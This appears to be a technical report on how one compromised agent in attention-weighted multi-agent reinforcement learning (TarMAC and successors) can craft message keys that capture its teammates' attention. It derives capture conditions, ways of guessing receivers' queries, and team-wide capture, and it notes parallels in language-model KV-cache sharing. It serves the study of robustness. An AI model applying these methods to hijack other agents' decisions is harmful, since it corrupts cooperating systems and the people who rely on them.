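# How one malicious teammate can exploit attention-weighted communication

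## How agents attend to each other's messages, and what a compromised sender controls

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (such as drones, robots or simulated cars) learn a joint task by trial and error. With attention-weighted communication, each agent sends its teammates a message, a short list of numbers, at every time step. The receiving agent scores the messages, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses the weighted average in its own decision, so that relevant messages count for more than irrelevant ones. Because the sender supplies part of what the receiver scores, an adversary who takes over one agent can shape its messages to score highly. The shares must add up to one, so this also reduces the weight given to the other teammates' messages.

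### Teams that see only part of their world

Agents communicate because none of them sees everything. In the traffic junction, a common test task in this literature, each simulated car typically sees only the 3 × 3 block of grid cells around it and chooses at each step between gas and brake. A car about to enter the junction needs to know what is coming from the side, and it can learn this only from another car's messages.

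Researchers usually model such tasks as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world is in some state $s$. Agent $i$ receives an observation that reveals part of $s$, and chooses an action $a_i$. The actions of all $N$ agents together move the world to a new state and earn the whole team a single reward. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, write an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, as

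$$\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$$

where $\tau_i$ is everything agent $i$ has observed and done so far and $m_{-i}$ stands for the messages from everyone else. The term $m_{-i}$ is the opening for an attack, since whoever writes a message has a hand in the action. The shared reward matters too. No agent gains by misleading another during training, so the trained policies have had no practice in doubting a message.

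Designers commonly train the agents together and then have them act separately. During training, a central network called the critic receives the global state or every agent's internal state and estimates how good a joint action is. At run time there is no critic, and each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026) states in its general account of these systems that the learned parameters then stay fixed. A team under attack therefore does not learn from the deception and keeps processing misleading messages by the same rules.

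### Uniform averaging

The simplest way to combine messages is to average them. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, did this in a system called CommNet. Each agent transmits its hidden state, the list of numbers in which its network keeps a running summary of the situation, and agent $j$ receives

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

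where $J$ is the number of agents and $h_{j'}$ the hidden state of agent $j'$. Even this helps a good deal. In their traffic junction the failure rate fell from 9.4% for cars that did not communicate to 1.6% for CommNet, with the same kind of recurrent network in both. When the experimenters cut the cars' vision to zero, CommNet still succeeded 90% of the time.

CommNet's formula leaves out the receiver's own state, but other versions include it. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) re-implements CommNet with a sum over all $N$ agents divided by $N$. The baseline for everything that follows is uniform averaging, which gives each of $N$ messages the fixed weight $1/N$.

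Under uniform averaging, a compromised agent's message in a team of five has a weight of one fifth at every step. The agent can send damaging content, and if message values are unbounded, extreme ones will shift the average a long way. But it can't increase its weight by changing its message.

When all messages are treated equally, useless ones get as much room as vital ones. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) argues that agents in a large team cannot pick out the valuable information from what everyone broadcasts, so communication barely helps and can even harm learning.

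### TarMAC step by step

In *TarMAC*, Das, Gervet and colleagues (2019) brought keys and queries into this field as a way of targeting messages. Their motivating example is a search-and-rescue team, where news of smoke in the kitchen matters to the firefighter but is largely meaningless to the bomb-defuser. They wanted messages to reach the teammate who needs them, without anyone programming in advance who that is.

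At time step $t$, agent $i$ updates a hidden state of 128 numbers from two inputs, its local observation and the averaged message it has just received. One output of the network picks the action. Another produces the outgoing message, which has two parts:

$$m_i^t = [\,k_i^t,\; v_i^t\,]$$

Receivers use the key $k_i^t$, which Das and colleagues call a signature, to judge a message's relevance. The value $v_i^t$ is the message's content. In the standard configuration, the key has 16 numbers and the value has 32. The agent broadcasts the same key and value to all receivers.

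One time step later, receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j^{t+1}$, also 16 numbers long, from its own hidden state. It compares the query with each incoming key by a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. It then divides by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$, which for 16 numbers means dividing by 4. The outcome is the score of sender $i$ with receiver $j$:

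$$s_{ji} = \frac{q_j^{t+1} \cdot k_i^t}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A dot product is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and for a given direction it grows with the length of either vector. Dot products also tend to get larger when the vectors have more entries, and the division offsets this.

The receiver turns its scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

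$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} e^{s_{jl}}}$$

Finally it adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

$$c_j^{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ji}\, v_i^t$$

As an invented example, suppose a receiver in a team of four computes scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11, so the weights are roughly 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Uniform averaging would have given 25% each. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. Every message keeps some weight because an exponential is never zero.

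The sum runs over all $N$ agents, including the receiver, so an attacker's message also competes for softmax weight with the receiver's own last message, which the attacker's messages cannot rewrite. Das and colleagues found that this self-attention improved performance, especially once an agent had reached its goal and only needed to stay there. The receiver's own observation also enters its hidden state separately from $c_j$, so a sender with most of the weight in the average does not necessarily control the receiver's decision.

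The sender also can't see the receiver's query before choosing its key, because it issues the key at step $t$ and the receiver forms the query at step $t+1$. It has to design the key to match the query the receiver will probably form.

### The agent that seeks blue

Das and colleagues show the mechanism in a grid world of coloured shapes, where each agent sees a 5 × 5 patch around itself and must find a shape of a given colour. In their example, two agents seek red, one seeks green, and agent 4 seeks blue. At step 6, agent 2 passes a blue shape and agent 4 starts to attend to agent 2. By step 21, agent 4 has reached blue. Das and colleagues think agent 2's key likely encodes the colour it observes and agent 4's query encodes its goal, so the two match and agent 2's message gets a high weight. The value carries the coordinates that agent 4 needs.

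The attention weight depends on the sender's key as well as the receiver's query, so the sender helps determine how much of a message the receiver takes in. The whole problem depends on this influence. They present it as the point of the design, because it lets a sender write a key that suits "cars travelling on the west to east road" without knowing which cars those are.

In a loyal team, the key encodes the colour the agent sees, and the value gives its location. The network learned this pairing in training because it earned reward. The formulas don't tie the key to the value, or either of them to an observation. An adversary in control of agent 2 could therefore send the key for blue while standing on bare floor, and put the coordinates of an empty corner in the value. Agent 4's network would compute the same high weight as before.

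When all agents are honest, attention improves performance on some tasks but not others. When all four agents sought red on the larger grid, TarMAC and a version that averaged the messages both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the agents had different targets, TarMAC reached 85.8% and averaging reached 82.4%, each with a standard error of two to two and a half points. On a hard version of the traffic junction with up to 20 cars, TarMAC reached 84.6% with a single round of messages, compared with 78.9% for CommNet. The benefit seems to come from cases where receivers need different information, as one would expect, and it is fairly modest in these single-round comparisons.

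### Gates decide whether to communicate

Some systems use the word "attention" for a different mechanism. In ATOC, Jiang and Lu's system, an attention unit reads only an agent's own encoded observation and intended action, and outputs the probability that communicating would help. If the probability is high enough, the agent recruits a limited number of nearby teammates, chosen by proximity and by whether another agent has already recruited them, and a recurrent network merges the group's internal states. ATOC never compares a query with a sender's key. A compromised agent could still corrupt the merged result once it was in the group, but it would have to move closer to get picked, because its messages don't affect the choice.

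IC3Net, by Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a binary gate to CommNet. Each agent sets its own gate $g$ to 1 (communicate) or 0 (stay silent), and the receiver gets the average

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\, C \sum_{j' \neq j} g_{j'}\, h_{j'}$$

where $C$ is a learned matrix. The divisor remains $J-1$ however many agents fall silent. Silence therefore shrinks the average and does not hand the missing share to those who are still sending. A compromised sender can leave its gate open all the time, and its weight will still be $1/(J-1)$ and no more.

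A team can use both gates and keys. Das and colleagues put TarMAC's attention behind IC3Net's gate for competitive settings in which an agent may want to hide what it knows. Vijay and colleagues did something similar to save bandwidth, and also tried replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. The weights no longer have to add up to one, so a high score for one message does not lower the weights of the others. On a task where one agent must tell a secret to four others, plain TarMAC performed worst of their architectures and the sigmoid version performed best. This was a single simple task, and they were not studying attacks, but the result suggests that competition between senders is a design choice that some teams can do without.

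### Sender-supplied keys in current systems

TarMAC is old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use it as a baseline, for instance in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and new systems reuse its structure. In MARC, by Pina and colleagues, the keys and values come from each sender's observation history, multiplied by trained matrices, and the queries come from initial message embeddings. The weights are again a softmax over scaled dot products.

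*Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment* (Fan, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to drones that serve as radio relays. Each drone averages over itself and the neighbours whose signal is strong enough. A drone broadcasts one embedding $h$ of 64 numbers, and the formulas derive its key as $W_k h$ and its value as $W_v h$ with trained matrices. This may give no extra protection, even though the sender no longer writes the key and the value separately. If the key and value together have no more than 64 entries, and the matrix formed by stacking $W_k$ and $W_v$ has full rank, then every combination of key and value can be produced by some embedding. TarMAC's sizes, 16 and 32, would meet the first condition because they total 48.

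Language models have begun to exchange keys and values as well. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists methods in which one model sends another its key-value cache, the stored keys and values for every token it has read, so that the receiver can continue as if it had read the text itself. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a receiver can use caches from several agents, with a learned conversion where the models differ. The softmax there runs over tokens rather than agents, so TarMAC's arithmetic does not carry over directly, but the sender still supplies the keys that the receiver's queries are matched against.

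*HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) works differently. The receiver first picks a topic and then a teammate, using learned affinities between teammates and topics, and only then contacts that teammate. A compromised agent therefore cannot use what it sends in that round to influence whether it is selected. If it is selected, though, it is the receiver's only source for that round, because the slots for all other senders stay empty.

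### One insider, at run time

In this threat model, an adversary controls one team member's outgoing messages after training has finished, while every other agent runs its trained policy unchanged. In TarMAC, the adversary chooses 48 numbers per time step, 16 for the key and 32 for the value. It can choose any values unless the channel or the receiver has a built-in check, whereas a loyal agent can send only what its network produces from its hidden state.

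| Quantity | Who computes it | What the insider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Key and value of the compromised agent | The compromised agent | Set them freely |
| Keys and values of the other agents | Each agent, from its own hidden state | Nothing directly |
| Query | The receiver, from its own hidden state | Nothing directly |
| Attention weight of the compromised agent | The receiver, by the softmax | Raise or lower it through its own key |
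| Trained parameters of the receiver | Fixed since training | Nothing |

A compromised agent doesn't directly control its teammates' queries or keys, but the values it sends affect their hidden states, which produce their next queries and keys. Over several steps, it may therefore be able to nudge what its teammates look for and what they send.

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) formalises almost the same threat. A malicious agent follows its ordinary action policy, so its actions do not reveal it, and uses a separate adversarial policy to alter its messages. The other agents do not know who is malicious. This attacker is more constrained than the one described here, because its training objective penalises the distance between the altered message and the one the agent would otherwise have sent. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) considers a similar attacker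 in robots run by language models, who controls one robot and its normal messages but cannot modify model parameters or tamper with the communication software.

An outsider who intercepts messages has different powers from a malicious teammate. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker who sits between the agents and alters some of the messages that a single victim receives. This attacker can alter messages from several senders at once, but must keep each change within a small, fixed distance of the original to avoid detection. It ranks the incoming messages by how strongly a small change in each would affect the victim's decision, then perturbs the top few. It can therefore target messages that already influence the victim, whereas an insider controls only its own message and must make that message influential.

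Cryptographic signatures let a receiver detect whether someone has altered a message in transit, but they do nothing against an insider, because the insider's message really does come from the agent that claims to have sent it.

### How much the adversary knows

An insider who wants a high score needs some idea of the receivers' queries, so its strength depends on its knowledge. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, distinguish four levels, which they use to test a filter for suspicious messages:

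- A *faulty* agent sends wrong messages without pursuing any goal, as a broken sensor might.
- A *naive* agent manipulates on purpose, knowing how its teammates encode messages, choose actions and combine normal messages, but it is unaware that they may have defences.
- A *cautious* agent suspects that some defence exists without knowing which, and so keeps its messages within the range of normal ones.
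- An *omniscient* agent knows the defence in full and optimises directly against it.

Like the cautious agent, the attacker in Xue and colleagues' work keeps its messages close to normal ones, but it starts without access to the team's networks and has to learn what works.

A real adversary could know much of what an omniscient one is assumed to know. In TarMAC, all agents use the same network parameters, and the loyal agents in Mitchell and colleagues' work likewise share their functions for encoding, combining and acting. An adversary that can read the memory of the agent it has captured therefore has the weights that produce every teammate's query, as well as the defence if that is part of the shared network. It still lacks the teammates' current hidden states, so it has to estimate their queries from the messages they send and from what it can see of their situation.

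## How a crafted key gains most of one receiver's attention

An adversary that holds the team's shared parameters can estimate the query a teammate will form. The softmax formula shows that the adversary's key needs only a loose match with that query to gain most of the teammate's attention. The figures below were calculated for this report from TarMAC's formulas, not measured on a trained team. Experimental results are cited by the name of the study they come from.

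### The score an attacker needs

Take one receiver at one time step. Let $s$ be the compromised sender's score and $a$ the attention weight it gets. TarMAC's softmax is the standard one, which Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, write with an adjustable temperature that TarMAC in effect leaves at 1. If the other $N-1$ scores are all zero, each adds $e^0 = 1$ to the total in the denominator, so

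$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N - 1}$$

Solving for $s$ gives the capture condition, the score that produces a weight of $a$:

$$s = \ln\frac{(N-1)\,a}{1-a}$$

| Attacker's weight | Team of 5 | Team of 20 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| 90% | 3.58 | 5.14 | 6.79 |
| 99% | 5.98 | 7.54 | 9.19 |

The logarithm splits into two parts, $\ln(N-1)$ for the size of the team and $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for the weight the attacker wants. Raising that weight from 90% to 99% takes another 2.40 points in a team of any size. Increasing the team from 5 agents to 20 adds only 1.56 points to the required score, and doubling a large team adds about 0.69. Even with a thousand agents, a score of 9.10 is enough for 90%.

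Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove the same condition for language models in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, and treat it as a weakness of the softmax. As the text gets longer, a relevant word needs an ever larger lead in attention score to keep its weight, and a trained model may not produce that lead. An attacker can meet the condition more easily because it can choose a slightly larger key.

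The proposed replacement for the softmax would make it even easier for a crafted key to capture a receiver's attention. It belongs to a family of functions that give low-scoring messages a weight of exactly zero. With sparsemax, the best-known member, a message that scores 1 higher than every other gets all the weight, however many senders there are.

Honest scores of zero are a convenience. In general the attacker needs

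$$s = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} + \ln\sum_{\text{honest } l} e^{s_l}$$

so an honest teammate with a good match raises the bar. If one of the four honest messages in a team of five scores 3 and the rest score zero, the attacker needs 5.34 for a weight of 90%, up from 3.58. Honest scores scattered at random around zero make less difference. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, they add at most half a point on average.

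In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the gap between the highest and lowest scores that holds whatever the honest scores are. If one key has a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, the other $N-1$ keys share at most $\epsilon$, so at least one of them has a weight of $\epsilon/(N-1)$ or less. The ratio of two softmax weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so the gap must be at least $\ln\frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$. This is the capture condition with $a = 1-\epsilon$.

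Trained attention does produce score gaps as large as the 5.14 an attacker needs. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in every attention head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. In a team of 20, a gap of 5.69 would let one sender take up to 94% of the weight. This is only a rough guide, because language models are not agent teams and scores over thousands of tokens will tend to spread further than scores over twenty messages.

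### From a score to a key

A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors, so

$$s = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

TarMAC's keys have 16 numbers, so the divisor is 4. Suppose the query also has length 4, as it would if its entries were typically about 1 in size. The query's length then cancels the divisor, so the score of a key that points in exactly the same direction as the query equals the key's length. The table of scores can then also be read as a table of lengths for such keys.

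In a team of 20, the attacker gets 90% of the receiver's attention weight by sending the receiver's own query, multiplied by 1.29, as its key. In a team of five, multiplying the query by 0.90 is enough.

The further the key points away from the query, the longer it must be to reach the same score. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so the key must be twice as long as one that points in the query's direction. This ratio is the same if the query has length 2. Past 90 degrees the score is negative, and a longer key lowers the weight.

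A key that points in the same direction as the query can take most of the weight without being longer than the query. If both have length 4 and the other scores are zero, the key takes 93% of the weight in a team of five and 74% in a team of 20. In language models, even a short key can draw much of the attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examines why this happens with the first token of a text, which is often unimportant. Its key is markedly shorter than the keys of other tokens, but it draws a large part of the attention because the angle between it and the queries is small.

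### What the honest senders lose

The attacker's gain comes entirely out of the other senders' weights, a competition that *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) describes as inherent in the softmax. Let $\beta_i$ be the weight that honest sender $i$ would have if the attacker's message were missing. With the attacker present, it is

$$\alpha_i = (1-a)\,\beta_i$$

The attention on every honest message, including the receiver's own last message, shrinks by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same. Without an attacker, a car at the traffic junction might give 60% of its attention to a teammate's warning about a vehicle coming from the side. If a compromised car captures 90% of the attention, the warning's share drops to 6%. The attacker does this without altering or contradicting the warning, and may not know the warning exists.

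The sigmoid that Vijay and colleagues tried removes this second harm because it leaves the weights "decoupled" (*Better Models, Faster Training*, 2026). In a team of five where every honest score is zero, each honest message has a sigmoid weight of one half. The attacker can raise its own weight to almost 1 without changing the other four, so it gets at most a third of the total weight, though its false content still gets through. If the honest scores were strongly negative, the honest weights would already be small, and the attacker could dominate without lowering them.

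### How far the receiver's input moves

A high weight does damage only through the value it multiplies. Let $\tilde v$ be the attacker's value and $\bar v = \sum_i \beta_i v_i$ the honest weighted average, which the receiver would compute without the attacker's message. The receiver's input becomes

$$c = a\,\tilde v + (1-a)\,\bar v$$

and the shift away from the honest average is

$$c - \bar v = a\,(\tilde v - \bar v)$$

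The length of the shift is the attacker's weight times the distance between its value and the honest weighted average. The shift includes both harms, the false content added ($a\tilde v$) and the honest content lost ($-a\bar v$).

Suppose a message's value directly encoded the column where a blue shape lies. The honest messages indicate column 10, and the attacker reports column 30. In a team of 20, uniform averaging gives the attacker's message 5% of the weight, which moves the estimate one column, to 11. If the message gets 90% of the attention instead, it moves the estimate 18 columns, to 28.

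### Why limits on the values matter so much

Under uniform averaging, a malicious sender can't raise its weight, but it may not need more weight to do harm. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2022) gives the example of an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates send. An attacker can skew that average by reporting extreme coordinates.

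Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove how complete this control is. Their setting is distributed training, in which many computers send proposed updates to a server that combines them, and one computer may send anything at all. They show that no combination with fixed non-zero weights can withstand even one such sender. For a plain average the proof takes one line. To force the result to be any chosen vector $u$, the attacker sends

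$$\tilde v = N u - \sum_{\text{honest } i} v_i$$

and everything cancels except $u$. Hitting $u$ exactly requires knowledge of the honest values, which Blanchard and colleagues grant their attacker. An attacker without it can still push the average as far as it likes, only with worse aim.

Statisticians express this through the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to move an estimate without limit. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) notes that the mean of $n$ numbers has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because sending a single number to infinity sends the mean there too. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) calls this the worst possible value and contrasts it with the median, which tolerates corruption of up to half the data.

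So if values have no limit, attention adds no failure in principle that averaging did not already have. In TarMAC the weights depend on the keys alone, which means that the attacker can settle its key first and then work out the value for whatever weight results:

$$\tilde v = \bar v + \frac{u - \bar v}{a}$$

Attention changes how extreme that value has to be. To move the input by 10 units in a team of 20, an attacker with the uniform weight of 5% must send a value 200 units from the honest average. With 90% of the attention, the value only has to be about 11 units away. This difference matters a great deal to a cautious adversary of the kind Mitchell and colleagues describe, which keeps its messages within the normal range.

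The attacker can shift the average without limit, but the effect on the receiver's behaviour is limited. TarMAC's receiver passes the average into a gated recurrent unit, a standard network component whose hidden state stays between −1 and 1 in every entry. A very large input pushes some of those entries to their limits but no further. The attacker can still choose whichever input leads to the worst action.

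Suppose the receiver clips or rejects values outside some range, so that no two acceptable values are more than a distance $D$ apart. The honest average lies among the honest values, so the attacker's value can be at most $D$ away from it. The attacker can then shift the result by at most $D/N$ under uniform averaging, but by as much as $aD$ under attention, which approaches $D$ as the attacker's weight $a$ approaches 1.

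| Team size | Largest shift, uniform averaging | Largest shift, 90% of attention | Score needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 D | 0.90 D | 3.58 |
| 20 | 0.05 D | 0.90 D | 5.14 |
| 100 | 0.01 D | 0.90 D | 6.79 |

For example, if each of a value's 32 numbers must lie between −1 and 1, $D$ is about 11.3. One malicious agent among 20 can then shift a plain average by at most 0.57, but with 90% of the attention it can shift the input by up to 10.2.

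Attention creates a vulnerability that averaging lacks. When messages are averaged, every additional honest teammate dilutes the attacker's message. With attention, each one only slightly raises the score the attacker needs to gain most of the receiver's attention, and once the attacker reaches that score, the team's size gives no protection. Clipping message values and relying on the average to limit the attacker's influence therefore works in CommNet, which averages messages, but not in TarMAC, which weights them by attention.

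When values are bounded, the useful measure of an attacker's influence is the largest shift it can cause, because the breakdown point can't distinguish averaging from attention. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) observes that when a constant limits all distances, there is no breakdown point and the result always counts as robust. Both methods would therefore count as robust, even though a single attacker can shift the result by at most 5% of the possible range under averaging but by 90% under attention.

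### The amplification factor

Dividing the compromised sender's attention weight by the $1/N$ it would have under uniform averaging gives the amplification factor:

$$A = \frac{a}{1/N} = N a$$

In a team of 20, a weight of 0.9 gives a factor of 18, so the attacker has as much influence as 18 ordinary senders would under averaging. A weight of 0.05 gives a factor of exactly 1, and a weight of 0.01 gives 0.2, which means attention reduces the attacker's influence to a fifth of what it would be under averaging. If the other scores are zero, the attacker gets a weight of 0.01 when its score is −1.65, which happens when its key points somewhat away from the query. The factor can approach $N$ but never reach it, because the softmax always gives the other senders some weight.

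With bounded values, the factor is also the ratio between the largest possible shifts under the two schemes, $aD$ and $D/N$. For a particular set of messages, the ratio of the actual shifts can differ from this factor because attention weights the honest messages unequally. Their weighted average may be closer to the attacker's value than their plain average is, or further from it.

Veličković and colleagues show that if the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/N$, so the amplification factor cannot exceed $e^{\delta}$. With a gap of 1, no sender can count for more than 2.7 ordinary ones. For the gaps they measured in Gemma, the limit is around 300, which adds no constraint in a team of 20, where the factor cannot exceed 20 anyway.

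### When weight and harm come apart

The amplification factor measures a compromised sender's influence, but the sender may do little with it. If its value equals the honest weighted average, the shift is zero at any attention weight. If it sends all zeros instead, the receiver is left with $(1-a)\bar v$, which is a tenth of the honest average when the attacker holds 90% of the attention. The receiver may then behave much as it would if it had received no messages.

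Trained models contain many tokens that receive high attention weight but have little effect. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model divides an image into thousands of small patches and turns each into a token with its own key and value. A few of these tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large part of the attention whatever the question is. In four of the models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer measured, but because their values were small, they contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. Editing the sinks' keys to remove this attention changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern in five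 open-weight language models, where the value at the sink is 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical one.

The Gemma-4 family behaved differently from the other models in Zhang and colleagues' study. Its sinks' keys also pointed along the sink direction, but their values were of ordinary size and dominated the attention output of their layers. Editing these keys noticeably changed the model's answers. The keys attracted attention in Gemma-4 and the other models, but the size of the values determined whether that attention affected the answers.

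These sinks arose in training, and the rest of each network developed around them. A receiver in an agent team has not been trained to handle a teammate that suddenly takes 90% of its attention and sends zeros. The low output of sinks is therefore weak evidence that capture will be harmless, though it does show why the value should be measured as well as the weight.

In the opposite case, the attacker sends a damaging value but its key earns a negligible weight. If values are bounded, a weight of 1% limits the shift to $0.01D$, a fifth of what averaging would allow in a team of 20. If values are unbounded, the attacker can make up for the low weight by sending a value a hundred times further away. Sparsemax would stop this by giving the badly matched key a weight of exactly zero, which cancels any finite value, though it also makes capture easier for a well-matched key.

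### Guessing the query

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the receiver's query, but in practice it has to send its key before the query exists. If it can't predict the query at all, its safest key is a list of zeros, which scores zero against every query. This key gets about the uniform weight if the honest scores are also near zero, but much less if an honest teammate has a strong match. For example, in a team of five, if one honest score is 3 and the others are zero, the zero key gets 4% of the attention.

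A key with a random direction is unreliable because, in 16 dimensions, two random directions are usually close to a right angle. In a team of 20, a key of length 5.14 would take 90% of the attention if it pointed in the same direction as the query, but with a random direction it will usually score between −1.3 and 1.3. Making it ten times longer gives it roughly a 35% chance of reaching the score needed for 90%. No length can raise that chance above one half, because half of all directions point away from the query, and lengthening a key that points away only moves its weight closer to zero.

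The attacker is much more likely to succeed if the receiver's queries share a constant part. Suppose this part has length 2, a random part brings the typical query length to 4, and the attacker knows only the constant part. A key of length 10.3 in the direction of the constant part gets at least 90% of the attention weight about half the time, and a key twice as long does so about 88% of the time.

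Zhang and colleagues' experiments show how strongly a shared direction can affect attention. In each of four models, they took eight random image tokens and replaced their keys with the key of the text-sink, the token in the text that draws most of the question's attention. Those eight tokens, out of thousands in some of the models, then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. Tokens given random keys of the same length received at most 9%. The researchers did not need to tailor the key to the question, since largely the same image tokens acted as sinks when they replaced the real questions with a generic prompt. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, describe a related weakness in image models, whose queries can cluster so that one key is close to most of them.

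Large models develop a sink direction over long training, but a small network that has learned to drive through a junction may not have one as strong. An attacker with a copy of the team's parameters can check by running the copied policy through many simulated situations, recording the receiver's queries and averaging them. If the average vector is long compared with the variation around it, a key pointing in the same direction will attract the receiver's attention at most time steps, even if the attacker doesn't know the receiver's current query.

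## When one message can sway the whole team

A TarMAC agent broadcasts the same key to everyone, but each teammate compares that key with its own query, so a key that scores highly with one teammate may score badly with another. Whether one message can capture the whole team's attention depends on the relative directions of their queries. The worked examples are again calculated from TarMAC's formulas, not measured, and assume that honest messages score zero.

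### One key, many queries

To capture every receiver's attention, the attacker needs a key $k$ that scores above zero with every query $q_j$:

$$q_j \cdot k > 0 \quad \text{for every loyal receiver } j$$

If a key is within 90 degrees of every query, the attacker can lengthen it until even its lowest score meets the capture condition. Such a key exists only if the queries all lie in one half-space, meaning on the same side of some flat boundary through the origin.

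Suppose that only two of the 16 numbers in each query are nonzero and that every query has length 4. One receiver's query is (3.46, 2) and another's is (3.46, −2), so they point 30 degrees above and below the horizontal axis. A key of $(L, 0)$ scores $0.87L$ with both. In a team of 20, it gets 90% of both receivers' attention when $L$ is 5.9, only slightly more than the 5.1 needed for one perfectly matched receiver. Any query of the same length between these two gives the key a higher score, so if all 19 loyal queries were in this range, one message would get at least 90% of every loyal teammate's attention.

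Now suppose the two queries are (4, 0) and (−4, 0). A key $(x, y)$ scores $x$ with the first receiver and $-x$ with the second. If it gets 90% of the first receiver's attention, it gets 0.03% of the second's, and a longer key only makes the split more extreme.

Between these two cases, the length needed grows slowly until the queries are nearly opposed.

| Angle between the two queries | Key length for 90% with both, team of 20 |
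|---|---|
| 0° | 5.1 |
| 60° | 5.9 |
| 120° | 10.3 |
| 160° | 29.6 |
| 180° | No length is enough |

Three queries can make it impossible for any key to score positively with all of them, even if no two of the queries point in opposite directions. For example, three queries of equal length that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero. Any key's scores with them then also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

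In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) prove a related condition for language models, where many tokens often attend to the first one. For some choice of query and key matrices to make a whole group of tokens attend most to a single token, the group's vectors must lie in a half-space, and so must the differences between that token's vector and all the others. An attacker in an agent team can't choose the matrices, but it can write any key, so it only needs the loyal agents' queries to lie in a half-space.

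The attacker has much more room in 16 dimensions than in a flat drawing. If the queries point in random directions, Wendel's theorem gives the chance that they all fit into one half-space. That chance is 100% for up to 16 receivers, 99.9% for the 19 loyal receivers in a team of 20, 50% for 32 receivers, and less than one in a trillion for 99.

In a small team, then, a suitable key almost always exists, but the attacker may not be able to find it. Suppose a team of five has four loyal members whose queries are all at right angles to each other. The sum of the four queries makes an angle of 60 degrees with each, so a key of length 7.2 in that direction takes 90% of each receiver's attention. The attacker has to know all four queries to compute this key. If it knows only three and adds those, the resulting key scores zero with the fourth. When the queries cluster around one direction, the attacker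 needs to know only that direction, and a shorter key is enough.

These results depend on the dot product. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) shows that one step of a standard flocking model, with a suitable influence function, is also a form of attention. Each agent in that model weights the others by a function that decreases with distance, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming a distant position. The attacker also can't get more than half of any receiver's attention, because the receiver's own position enters the same sum at distance zero, where the weight is greatest.

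### Do agents' queries point the same way?

TarMAC's agents share parameters, so two agents with the same hidden state form the same query. But agents with different observations and goals have different hidden states, and targeted communication only works if their queries differ too.

Sharing can still give the queries a common part. If the layer that produces them multiplies the hidden state $h_j$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$, as such layers usually do, then

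$$q_j = (W\bar h + b) + W(h_j - \bar h)$$

where $\bar h$ is the team's average hidden state. The first part is the same for every agent, and the second is the agent's own. Let the common part have length $C$, and let no agent's own part be longer than $\rho$. If $C$ is greater than $\rho$, a key of length $L$ in the common direction scores at least $L(C-\rho)/4$ with everyone. With $C = 4$ and $\rho = 1$, a key of length 6.9 takes at least 90% of every receiver's attention in a team of 20.

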